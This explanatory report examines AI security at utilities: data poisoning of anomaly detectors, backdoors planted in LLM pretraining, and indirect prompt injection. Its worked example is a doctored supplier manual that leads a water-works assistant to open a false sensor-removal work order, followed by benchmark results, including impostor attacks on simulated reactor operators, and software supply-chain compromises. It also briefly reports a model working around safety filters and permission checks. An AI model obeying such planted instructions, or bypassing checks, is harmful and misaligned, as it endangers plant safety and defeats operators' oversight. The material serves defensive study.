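The detectors probably differ so much because of how they work. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training data, so a few attack snapshots in the training data make similar attacks look close to normal. PCA describes all the data with a few overall directions, and 1% of bad records barely changes them. The more stable detectors miss many attacks even with clean training data, about 31% for PCA and 42% for the isolation forest. But PCA's F1 score is less than 0.07 below the LSTM autoencoder's on clean data and more than 0.3 above it in the worst case. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the autoencoder.

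Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at small amounts, but at 10% it severely damaged some of the detectors that rely on distances or neighbours. Feature noise had little effect on any of the detectors, but the noise was random and small, at 15% of each value's usual variation. Steadily shifting one sensor in the same direction is a different attack, as the running average example showed.

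A plant can draw only limited conclusions from these results. All the data came from one small research plant. The researchers set each alarm threshold using unpoisoned data with labelled attacks, which few operators have. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what happened in the earlier water works example, where the program set its threshold from the poisoned records and a few bad ones raised it from 0.10 to 0.40. The researchers also tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others, and they tested the LSTM autoencoder on a different split of the data from the other detectors.

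The random split of the data for the other ten detectors probably exaggerates the collapse of LOF, KNN and ABOD. Two snapshots of the same attack, taken a second apart, could end up on opposite sides of the split between training and test sets, so the injected records may have been close to copies of the attacks in the test. An attacker who has rehearsed the planned attack on a similar plant could supply such records. Unlabelled records of some other fault would do less harm.

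However, the benchmark understates what a skilled attacker could do, because none of its methods optimises the poison against the detector. This matters most for PCA, whose performance hardly changed when the researchers added attack records at random. Rubinstein and colleagues had raised a PCA detector's miss rate sixfold with junk traffic designed to shift its principal components in the attacker's favour. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that PCA tolerates careless record-keeping, but weak evidence that it withstands an attacker who has studied it.

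### Language models and the number of documents

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the language-model assistant at the water works learned from text that its developer collected mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. People used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, so a larger training set would require more poisoned text. For the biggest models, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of writing.

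Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

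One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 created one in models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models probably learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A utility that fine-tunes an assistant on its own maintenance notes therefore can't rely on the number of notes to protect it from poisoning.

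Attackers can also tamper with web data at a realistic cost. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image collection, for about $60.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. Two later studies looked at post-training and got different answers.

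*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that poisoned 90 examples in a training set of 24,500, or 2% of the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor's trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. But the next stage of training, in which the model learned from clean pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor.

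In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published with Anthropic in October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then put the models through three clean stages of post-training to make agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted the attack as successful on a request if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

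| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text that occurs naturally on the target's computers | Trigger is a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The upward trend with size is worrying because the leading models have far more than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues could not afford to test whether the trend continues.

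Both studies used examples of harmless answers in the clean stage. This may explain the different outcomes, because such examples directly contradict a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests but have little to do with which commands an agent runs.

The near-constant number has not carried over to this more complicated behaviour. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in the matching run at the full dose. Each lower dose had only one run, and a dose 20 times larger than the smallest gave 0.8%, so the low figures are too noisy to compare with each other. Still, they suggest that 250 documents, though enough to make a model produce nonsense, are far too few to make an agent reliably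 run an attacker's command. All the models in this study were trained on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from it whether the required number stays constant as the training set grows.

### Checking where the data came from

How much poisoned data an attack needs depends on how the model learns. The effect on a running average depends on the attacker's share of recent readings, while a few records close to the planned attack can corrupt a nearest-neighbour detector. For a language model, the effect depends roughly on the number of poisoned documents. Limiting the share of bad data therefore protects some models much better than others, while keeping bad data out protects all of them.

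A plant is well placed to do this because its data come from a few hundred known devices. The first step is to give the detector's account permission only to read the historian. The plant can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the data, for each day's records and store it where the historian's users can't alter it. Before retraining, a program recomputes the fingerprints and rejects any day that doesn't match. This catches edits in the historian and in the exported file.

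The fingerprint doesn't catch the attack Kravchik and colleagues described, in which the attacker falsifies readings at the sensor, because the readings are already false when the fingerprint is made. It also doesn't catch wrong labels. To catch these, the plant needs a second source, such as the technician's hand tests of the chlorine or the operators' log checked against work orders.

A language-model developer has a much harder job. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to find nearly all the poisoned documents when they make up a thousandth of the text or less. The poisoned documents in their study also read like ordinary technical prose. Developers can reduce the risk by preferring trusted sources. The water works can't check any of this for a model it buys, so it has to protect itself by limiting what the assistant is allowed to do.

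### Limits that retraining can't move

Frozen reference limits are values that an engineer sets and the training program can't change. In the running-average example, the engineer might require *m* to stay between 45 and 55. The attacker could then push *m* to 55 in ten steps but no further, so no reading above 60 would pass. At the water works, capping the chlorine threshold at 0.15 would have prevented the jump to 0.40, no matter who edited the records.

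To notice the "Boiling Frog" attack, an engineer has to compare traffic with its level at a fixed point in the past. The attack raises traffic by 5% from one week to the next, which may not seem unusual, but after three weeks it is about 16% above its level before the attack.

The same idea works for models whose rules nobody can read. The plant keeps a set of recordings of past faults, test attacks and ordinary days, stored away from the historian. Before a retrained detector replaces the old one, it has to flag the faults and attacks and raise no alarm on the ordinary days. This test would catch a model that has become worse overall, or one corrupted to miss an attack similar to those in the set. It would not catch a backdoor, because the recordings don't contain the trigger.

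The limits are a nuisance because real processes change. When the plant installs a new pump or the river floods, someone has to decide whether to move the limits. If engineers set them wide enough for every season, an attacker in summer can use the range needed only in winter. Separate limits for each season reduce that range, but engineers need a year or more of trustworthy records to set them.

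### Choosing a model that tolerates bad data

A plant could choose a detector that did well in the benchmark, such as PCA or a one-class SVM. Both take little compute to train and lost little performance when the researchers corrupted the data. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) describe a variant of PCA that bad records influence less. It made the network detector resilient to their own poisoning attacks and kept its false alarms lower. An attacker who designs the poison for that variant might still be more effective than they were.

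Another option is to run two detectors of different designs. All 70 attempts to carry poison over from an autoencoder to a convolutional network failed, which suggests that an attacker would have to poison both on purpose. If only one raises an alarm, an engineer can look at the readings before the next retraining. But two detectors produce more false alarms than one, and the staff of a small control room may not have time to check them.

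For a small utility, removing write permissions comes first, because it costs almost nothing and blocks attackers who would change the data without going near a sensor. The fixed limits and saved recordings come next, since they work with the plant's existing detector and also catch accidental errors in the records. Replacing the detector is worth considering when the plant is buying one anyway, and the buyer should then ask how it performs after someone has added a day of bad data to its training set.

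## What changes when the AI is a language model that reads documents and uses tools?

A detector that learns from sensor readings takes in numbers from known devices, so a plant can fingerprint the detector's records and cap its thresholds. The language-model assistant at the water works reads text written by suppliers, customers and strangers, and that text can contain instructions. A planted sentence can therefore make the assistant take an action as well as misjudge a situation.

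### Where language models enter the work

A power grid operator may switch between reading a market manual, going through SCADA readings, running a program that calculates power flows, checking whether a line would overheat and writing a report. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can connect these steps by turning a plain-English request into the right inputs for each program. One research system, GridMind, links a model to programs that plan generation and test what would happen if a line failed. Another, Grid-Agent, proposes fixes when a grid exceeds its operating limits and tests them in an isolated simulation. Such agents are still rarely used for engineering work that needs verified calculations.

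Paperwork is an easier place to start. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reviews research in which language models extract products' chemical composition from safety data sheets, plan maintenance from past records, compare suppliers' offers and fill in customs records. Other software or staff may then act on the result without seeing the original document.

Language models may also advise operators on shift. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) considers an assistant that answers control-centre staff's questions about grid data. A similar assistant could summarise a burst of alarms, and an operator with two minutes to act would probably read the summary first.

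### One stream of text

A language model works by continuing text. At each step it calculates the probability of the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Before the model runs, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into a single list of tokens. Developers put markers around documents and train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model more likely to follow that priority. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends the command and the data separately, so the database doesn't mistake a customer's surname, such as Drop, for a command.

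Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write an agent's choice of action as a function of three inputs:

action = A(S, U, C)

*S* is the developer's instructions, *U* is the user's request and *C* is content from outside, such as a web page or a manual. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the malicious instruction in *U*. In indirect injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, the attacker puts it in *C*, for example by doctoring a manual. At the water works, an attacker needs a login for direct injection, but anyone whose text reaches the assistant can attempt indirect injection.

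In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether each of 423 messages from public news described an incident at a renewable energy facility. The models were right 89% to 94% of the time. The researchers then added a short instruction to the end of every message, telling the model to answer "no". All five models did so every time, missing all of the roughly 200 genuine incidents. An attacker could do this with only a rough idea of what the model is for and without seeing its answers.

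The same researchers also tried direct injection by an insider. They gave the models detailed electricity-meter data, told them to reveal only aggregated figures, and then extracted confidential data from all five. These models are now old, and some newer ones ignore such crude injections almost completely, though less obvious ones are harder to resist.

### From a supplier manual to a false work order

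Suppose a remote criminal downloads the genuine manual for the chlorine sensor at the water works, adds one sentence to the maintenance chapter, and emails the file to the office as a revised edition. The added sentence is in ordinary, readable print and is worded like a manufacturer's service notice about taking that sensor out of service. An office worker files the manual in the folder that the assistant searches.

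Nothing happens until a technician asks the assistant, weeks later, when the sensor is next due for calibration. The folder holds far more text than the model can be given at once, so the software searches for passages that resemble the question. It finds the doctored page because that page is about the sensor. The model's input now contains the developer's instructions, including how to open a work order, followed by the technician's question and the planted sentence. If the injection works, the model answers the calibration question correctly and also opens an order to remove the sensor.

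The order appears in the usual list with the right equipment number and a reference to the manual. A careful technician who looks up the reference will find the planted sentence, which seems to confirm the order. Once the sensor is gone, the PLC has no chlorine measurement, so it may continue at a fixed dose. The anomaly detector also loses its most useful reading. The water is still safe at this stage, but a dosing fault that would have raised an alarm in minutes could now go unnoticed until someone tests the water by hand.

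This attack can fail at many points. The mail filter may stop the file, the search may return a different page, the model may ignore the sentence or warn about it, and the technician may call the supplier. The attacker can't see which of these happened, but sending the same file to several hundred utilities costs almost nothing.

### Orders and corrections in compliance documents

Watson and colleagues tested a closely related attack. They set six tasks, including writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, and prepared five fictional source documents for each. They either hid a malicious instruction in the document or added it to the end of the prompt. The instructions told the model to ignore part of its task, omit or change information, break the required format or leak something confidential.

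Of 3,000 attempted attacks, 65.1% succeeded, but that average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three of the five, which were small open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The rate was 56% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 11% for a Claude Sonnet model that the paper identifies as version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.

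Instructions inside the document, like the one in the supplier manual, succeeded in 57.0% of attempts, compared with 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. The kind of instruction mattered more than its position. In the work-order task, instructions to change information succeeded 97% of the time, while instructions to leave something out succeeded 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet followed 45% of the instructions that changed information but at most 5% of the other kinds. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like an ordinary request, because people often tell a model that a figure is out of date.

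The researchers counted successes by searching each output for telltale text, so a warning that repeated the false value might also have counted. In one procurement task, Claude Sonnet reported a hidden instruction to change the price to one cent and kept the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned about a suspicious confidential reference number but leaked the number by including it in the warning.

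The results for the small models matter to plants because, as Rojas and colleagues note, open-weight models suit utilities that can't let operational data leave their network. A sensible confidentiality rule could therefore lead a water company to choose a model that is easier to hijack. Larger and newer open-weight models may resist hijacking better, so a buyer should test the exact model on its own documents.

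### Why filtering the text falls short

The obvious defence is to scan every document for malicious instructions before the model reads it. Ying and colleagues compared several defences in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The table gives results for the attack wording that worked best against an undefended agent. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

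| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 85% |
| Repeat the user's request after the document | 17.6% | 90% |
| Mark the document's text so that the model can recognise it as data | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Stop the task if a trained classifier detects an injection | 3.6% | 40% |

The classifier blocked most attacks, but with it in place the agent failed at more than half of its ordinary work, which few maintenance departments would accept. The attacks used fixed, published wordings, but an attacker who knows which classifier a plant uses can keep rewriting the sentence until it passes.

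Better filters will reduce the damage, but the problem is hard to solve. Filters look for instructions, and a maintenance manual consists largely of instructions to isolate a pump, remove a probe or replace a seal. A planted instruction looks like the others, and its wording doesn't show that someone other than the manufacturer wrote it. According to a blog post by shimonifrah, OpenAI's researchers consider spotting a malicious input as hard as spotting a lie.

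Ying and colleagues found that agents could often identify an injected instruction when asked directly, yet still obeyed it while carrying out a task. Their defence therefore uses a checker that sees the agent's proposed action but not the suspect document.

### A simulated control room under pressure

The assistant at the water works can only open work orders. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a far more ambitious role, running the control room of a simulated nuclear power station. Five copies of the same model act as a senior operator, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. They watch 14 plant variables, such as coolant pressure and temperature, and send one another messages and requests for action.

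The attacker can reach the operators only from outside, through four channels: messages from a member of the public or a regulator, from a supposed manager or maintenance worker, from a supplier, or from another AI agent that the operators consult. An attack lasts up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker learns roughly what happened, such as whether something blocked the message and how many alarms are active, and can adapt the next message.

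Fixed rules set the authority each action needs. They forbid some actions outright, such as switching off a safety system, and send high-impact ones to a scripted stand-in for a human approver. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant, so no language model has to judge whether a reply sounded dangerous.

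Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. In a second experiment, an attacking model wrote new messages for each of two models, in 574 sessions per model.

| Model playing the operators | Recorded attacks that succeeded | Fresh attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% | not tested |
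| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best against the recorded attacks but worse than GPT-5.4 mini against fresh ones. The recorded attacks couldn't respond to what the operators did, and the researchers had made some of them against a different model. A utility that tests a model only on a published list of attacks may therefore see it do much better than it would against a live attacker.

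The results of the fresh attacks also changed with the situation and the attacker's approach. The first two rows are averages over the four settings tested in each situation.

| Situation or approach | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant running normally | 17% | 37% |
| Small leak of reactor coolant | 31% | 38% |
| No optional safeguards | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| All ten optional safeguards | 20.2% | 38.5% |
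| Attacker poses as someone in authority | 37.8% | 54.2% |
| Attacker builds up gradually | 29.2% | 50.3% |
| Attacker claims urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% |
| Attacker tries to extract the operators' instructions | 9.0% | 10.6% |

A loss during the leak is harder to blame on the attacker, because a team of models might mishandle a leak even without interference. The safeguards included checks on who had sent a message, a two-person rule for important actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. They helped GPT-5.4 mini but made no clear difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because Claude Haiku more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose instead of formal requests, and the rules couldn't classify prose.

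GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku differed most when the plant was running normally with all ten safeguards and the safety adviser switched on. Adding the adviser reduced the share of sessions in which GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function from 20.8% to 1.4% (1 of 72), but raised Claude Haiku's from 33.3% to 43.1% (31 of 72). In the logs, Claude Haiku's adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4 mini's adviser rejected. The exact size of this gap is unreliable because it comes from a single run in one setting, with different attack messages for each model. Still, an adviser based on the same model as the operators may well share their weaknesses.

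Lee and colleagues put more weight on how little the four models' failures overlapped. At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 recorded attacks, but all four never failed in the same one. They infer that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could have blocked every attack. But if the models had failed independently at the measured rates, at least one would have failed in about 55 attacks, and the chance of all four failing in even one would have been about 2%. The results are therefore close to what chance alone would produce. With only one run per model on each attack, nobody can tell whether each model consistently fails on particular attacks or fails at random about a tenth of the time. A panel could help in both cases, unless an attacker finds a message that works on all its members.

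The benchmark allows ten turns because its designers expected pressure to build up, yet almost all successful attacks worked within the first three. Longer conversations matter in some other tests. Cisco found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% over several turns, compared with 2.2% and 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Those attacks tried to get forbidden answers from the model and did not involve a plant.

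These rates don't measure the chance of a nuclear accident, because the plant is a simple text simulation, the models are smaller than their developers' best, and a scripted approver can't do what a suspicious shift supervisor would. The most useful result for a real control room is that posing as someone in authority worked best against both models. A person who receives an unexpected order from head office can call back to check it, and a model needs some equivalent way to verify orders.

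### How much resistance improved in 2026

The leading models became much harder to hijack during 2026. Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most resistant models available. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

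How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

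*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which participants had to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time. The technician in the water works example also had no reason to suspect an attack, because the answer about calibration was correct.

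By September the reported rates were far lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of queries in which the model resisted an indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about one in 480. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. In the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described the model as the company's most robust yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

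OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses it for the test behind the 99.79% figure. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it may miss kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't produce. Readers also can't rank companies by their published figures, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed different tests, as VentureBeat found in mid-2026.

Newer models can be worse in some ways. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This is close to the weakness that impostors exploited in the simulated control room. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also saw resistance to jailbreaks (users' attempts to get round a model's rules) get worse in GPT-6.2.

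### What remaining rate would matter in a plant

A sentence planted in the manual stays there, so the model may read it many times. As with the false road sign, the attack has to succeed only once. The chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the chance of success at each reading and *n* is the number of readings.

If technicians ask about the chlorine sensor twice a week, the assistant reads the sentence about 100 times a year. With OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21%, the chance of at least one false work order in a year is 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19%. If the same manual reaches 500 water companies, their assistants read the sentence about 50,000 times a year and open about 105 false work orders.

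The formula probably overstates the risk to a single plant. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt gives 99% after 100 attempts under the formula, but the measured figure was 63%. Some attacks hardly ever work on a given model, however often the attacker tries them, while others work most of the time. A plant can't know in advance which kind of attack is in its manual, so an average over thousands of attacks is only a rough guide.

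Whether 19% is too high depends on what the false order asks for and whether a person checks it first. If technicians reject nine out of ten false orders, the chance that one gets through in a year falls to about 2%. A maintenance team that already receives several mistaken orders a month from its own staff might accept the risk for a request to repaint a door. The team shouldn't accept the risk for the removal of the plant's only chlorine sensor, or for any action that takes effect before a person sees it. With one of the small models that Watson and colleagues tested, the attack would probably succeed the first time the model read the page.

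### Hijacked, or simply wrong?

A language model can produce a false work order without any attacker. It may confuse two sensors with similar names or invent a calibration date. Rojas and colleagues point out that a model's output sounds equally confident whether its figures are right or wrong, and that nothing in its training forces a proposed grid schedule to obey the laws of physics. When they had a model schedule electric-car charging by itself, it left at least seven times as much of the demand unmet as the same kind of agent using an optimisation program.

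An engineer can tell such an error from a hijacking by asking the same question several times with the suspect document and several times without it. If the false order appears only when the document is present, the document is probably the cause. This test works only if the plant saved the exact text the model received, not just the technician's question.

Few experiments make the same comparison. Watson and colleagues ran 150 trials without an injection but didn't check whether the resulting documents were correct, so their study can't show how many false work orders the models would have written without one. NRT-Bench, however, treats unsafe actions that occur without an attacker as a separate category.

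An agent can also overstep its limits when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A security team looking only at the logs might mistake this for a hijacking and search for a planted document that doesn't exist.

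If the doctored manual gives a false calibration value but contains no instructions, a model that reports the value has done what the technician asked, and a person reading the same page would make the same mistake. Resistance to injection doesn't help, because there is no injected command to resist.

Rojas and colleagues propose a rule for the errors that models make on their own. The model may plan the work and explain the results, but it may report a number only if a trusted program calculated it and it passed a separate check. In their charging example, the agent that followed this rule matched the best possible schedule. The rule doesn't make the agent generally reliable. An agent that tried to fix simulated grid faults repaired only 17 of 39.

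The rule is also weaker against an attacker, because the model still decides what to put into the trusted program. Suppose a line can safely carry 400 megawatts, but an attacker has changed the equipment sheet to 500. The agent enters 500, and the program correctly calculates that a flow of 450 is within the limit. The separate check will also pass the result unless it takes the line's rating from a source the attacker couldn't edit.

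## How do attackers get in through the software around the model?

The power-grid agent in the last example calculated correctly from a false line rating. An attacker may not need to mislead a model, because every model runs on ordinary software that people can break into using conventional methods.

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat the model as one component of a system that also includes the data, the software libraries, the hardware and the environment in which the model runs. They argue that an intruder who has already broken into these parts will usually find it easier to tamper with them directly than to calculate adversarial examples. The intruder may want only to disrupt the model, not to steal anything. Smith and Ingram base this argument on work by Apruzzese and colleagues and on experience at Sandia National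 Laboratories, the US government research centre where they work, because nobody has counted the incidents.

### From the library to the supplier's cloud

The table follows the chain that puts a model into service and keeps it there, using the imaginary water works.

| Link | Typical flaw | Possible result at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | Someone slips malicious code into a package that the model needs | The code runs on the detector's server and can reach whatever that server can |
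| Downloaded weights (the model's parameters) | Opening the file runs code hidden in it | An attacker controls the engineer's computer |
| Data pipeline | Too many people can edit the scripts that prepare the data | One changed scaling factor shifts every reading the detector learns from |
| Training cluster | It accepts work from anyone, without a password | An outsider copies the plant's data or swaps the finished model |
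| Inference server, which runs the finished model | It answers anyone on the network | An intruder tries out false readings until some raise no alarm |
| Connectors to other systems | They can write where reading would do | An intruder edits the historian |
| Dashboards | Several people and programs share one password | A stolen password opens everything, and the logs don't show who used it |
| Supplier's cloud | It has a permanent connection into the control network | One break-in at the supplier reaches all its customers |

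If the inference server accepts requests from anyone on the office network, an intruder there can experiment on the detector directly instead of having to train a copy on stolen data.

Several of these links also join networks that the plant used to keep apart. Before the plant bought the detector, an intruder from the internet had to enter the office network and then get through the barrier in front of the control network. The detector's server now reads the historian on one side and downloads updates from the supplier's cloud on the other, so an intruder who takes it over can reach both sides. An engineer opened one connection for the updates and another for a dashboard that managers wanted to see from their desks, without anyone at the plant deciding to remove the barrier.

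### Model files that run code

Many developers save trained models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model. The program that opens the file carries out those instructions, which can include any command, so hidden code can run while the model is loading. The file can seem harmless because a trained model is mostly a long list of numbers. The model may also work perfectly, so testing its accuracy won't reveal the code.

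In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to Smith and Ingram, such models were still appearing there a year later, despite new safeguards. They are a tiny share of the models on the site, but one is enough to do harm if an engineer looking for a free forecasting model tries it on plant data. Its malicious code would run with the engineer's access, which probably includes the historian.

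Updating the software doesn't always solve the problem. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, lets developers put their own code inside a model. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks such code, but they could still run it from files made with an older version, because the library's developers wanted old models to keep working.

The plant can open unfamiliar files on an isolated computer first, or accept only formats that hold nothing but numbers, such as safetensors. Either precaution protects against hidden code, but neither would detect a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

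A model can also change between testing and use in the plant. To fit a detector onto a small controller, engineers often round its parameters, for example from 32 bits each to 8, a step called quantisation. If rounding keeps one decimal place, the nearly equal parameters 0.149 and 0.151 become 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can set many parameters close to such thresholds, so that the model behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves after rounding. The demonstrations that Smith and Ingram cite are all academic, but the plant can protect itself with little extra work by running its acceptance tests on the rounded model in the controller as well as on the original.

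### ShadowRay

Training a large model takes many computers. Ray, an open-source program, divides the work among them, and users send it jobs through a web interface. That interface ran any code it received without asking for a password.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two campaigns against Ray clusters. They work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, but their account is detailed and includes logs from compromised machines.

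The cause was a disagreement about who should provide the security. Ray's developers say that it belongs inside a strictly controlled network, so they regard the missing password as part of the design. They published advice on setting Ray up safely, but no patch for this weakness. Public databases list it as a vulnerability anyway, with a note that the developers dispute it. Many users connected their clusters to the open internet. Oligo saw a few thousand exposed servers when it first reported the problem and more than 230,000 in November 2025. Some of those are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the total is a poor guide to the number of victims.

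Attackers were already using the weakness in late 2023, and Oligo exposed that campaign in March 2024. A different group started a second campaign, possibly in September 2024, which Oligo noticed in early November 2025, up to 14 months later. The group had stayed hidden partly by using only about 60% of a machine's processing power and by naming its programs after ordinary system processes. When the code-hosting site GitHub blocked one of the group's accounts on 17 November, the group opened another within two hours.

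The attackers mainly gained free computing power, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. One captured cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also stole database passwords, including one with full control of a live database, and could see cloud keys, source code and private models. One server was connected to a 240-gigabyte archive that held years of a company's code, models and data. The attackers used some captured clusters to search the internet for more victims. Several gangs wanted the same machines and shut down one another's mining programs.

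Lumelsky and Elbaz name no utility among the victims. If the waterworks or the supplier of its detector had retrained the model on an exposed cluster, cryptocurrency miners would only have slowed the job. But the same access would also have let an intruder copy the historian records used for training or replace the finished model.

### LiteLLM, compromised twice in a year

Installing a library usually also installs other libraries it needs, and few users check them all. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python libraries. The package had the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the main tools for building models. The installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's own site, so people who installed a test version of PyTorch got the malicious package.

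The thefts of 2026 were harder to avoid because the malicious code came in genuine packages under their own names. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many language models through one interface. The assistant at the water works could easily depend on it without anyone at the plant knowing.

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. According to Akamai (2026), the attackers used an access token they had stolen from the Trivy project three weeks earlier. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes the next steps. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP released a doctored version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the system that tests and packages new versions, installed it automatically. This gave the group the tokens it needed to publish under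 LiteLLM's name, and on 24 March it put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

Accounts differ on how long those versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. The longer figure is more plausible because PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions of LiteLLM combined. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of installations requested the newest version instead of a fixed one, and these received the malicious code. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image used fixed versions and was not affected.

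The code searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. In August Hudson Rock (2026), a security company, reported that it had obtained 153 gigabytes of the stolen material, in 433,909 files, and had traced part of it to 2,488 company domains. CloudSEK (2026), another security company, lists Siemens, a leading maker of industrial controllers, among the organisations linked to the exposure, but stresses that being listed doesn't prove a breach. CloudSEK's count of 434,000 affected pipelines nearly equals the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so it may include the same pipeline many times. At least one company, Mercor, confirmed a breach linked to the attack (Fortune, 2026). Mercor supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

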